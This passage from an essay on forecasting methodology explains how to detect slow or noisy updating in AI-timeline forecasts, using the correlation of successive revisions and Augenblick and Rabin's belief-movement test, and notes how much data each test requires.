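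If the differences tend to have the same sign, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly, but this takes a long time to establish. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder to an earlier date in April 2026 and again in August, and his November forecast implies a third move in the same direction. Three revisions in random directions would all match a quarter of the time. If successive revisions really had a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who updated every quarter would need about four years to have an even chance of detecting it. Adding other forecasters wouldn't help much, because they all respond to the same news.

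Inconsistent answers make the test harder still. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then corrected himself after a closer look at his numbers, adding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Random errors tend to reverse at the next update, so pure noise of this kind gives successive revisions a correlation of −0.5, which can hide the positive correlation that slow updating produces. If there has been no important news, a forecaster can estimate her own noise by answering the same questions again a week later without looking at her earlier answers.

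### Comparing belief movement with the fall in uncertainty

A forecaster can also choose a deadline, such as the end of 2028, record her probability at each update, and compare her belief movement with the fall in p(1−p). If she starts at 77%, her expected total movement by the time the question resolves is 0.17.

The movement test and the test for predictable revisions find different faults. According to Augenblick and Rabin, the movement test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, which people show when they forget old evidence or overreact to new evidence. In their simulations, it was better at finding such common biases than a test of whether one revision predicts the next. The revision test is probably better for a forecaster who overreacts and then corrects herself at the next update, provided she reports often enough. Quarterly forecasts would miss an overreaction that she corrected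 within a week. The movement test can miss errors in forecasts that start at 50%. A forecaster who always went from 50% to 75% would be making an obvious mistake, but her movement would exactly match the fall in her uncertainty.

The main difficulty is again the number of questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the average version of the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. At 0.17 per question, that takes about 17 questions. The chances of an Automated Coder by 2028, 2029 and 2030 don't count as three separate questions, because the same news moves all of them. One person forecasting one milestone will never have enough data, though a group pooling forecasts of many unrelated events might. Noise also adds movement. If a forecaster's answers are typically five percentage points too high or too low at random, ten quarterly updates add about 0.05, more than a quarter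 of the expected total.

A forecast that barely moves isn't necessarily faulty either, as with the politician who runs a tiny risk of a gaffe every day. A comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes someone who gives a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who will learn nothing until it happens. She typically revises her forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point a week, so before then no one could tell from her forecasts whether she was updating correctly or had stopped paying attention.
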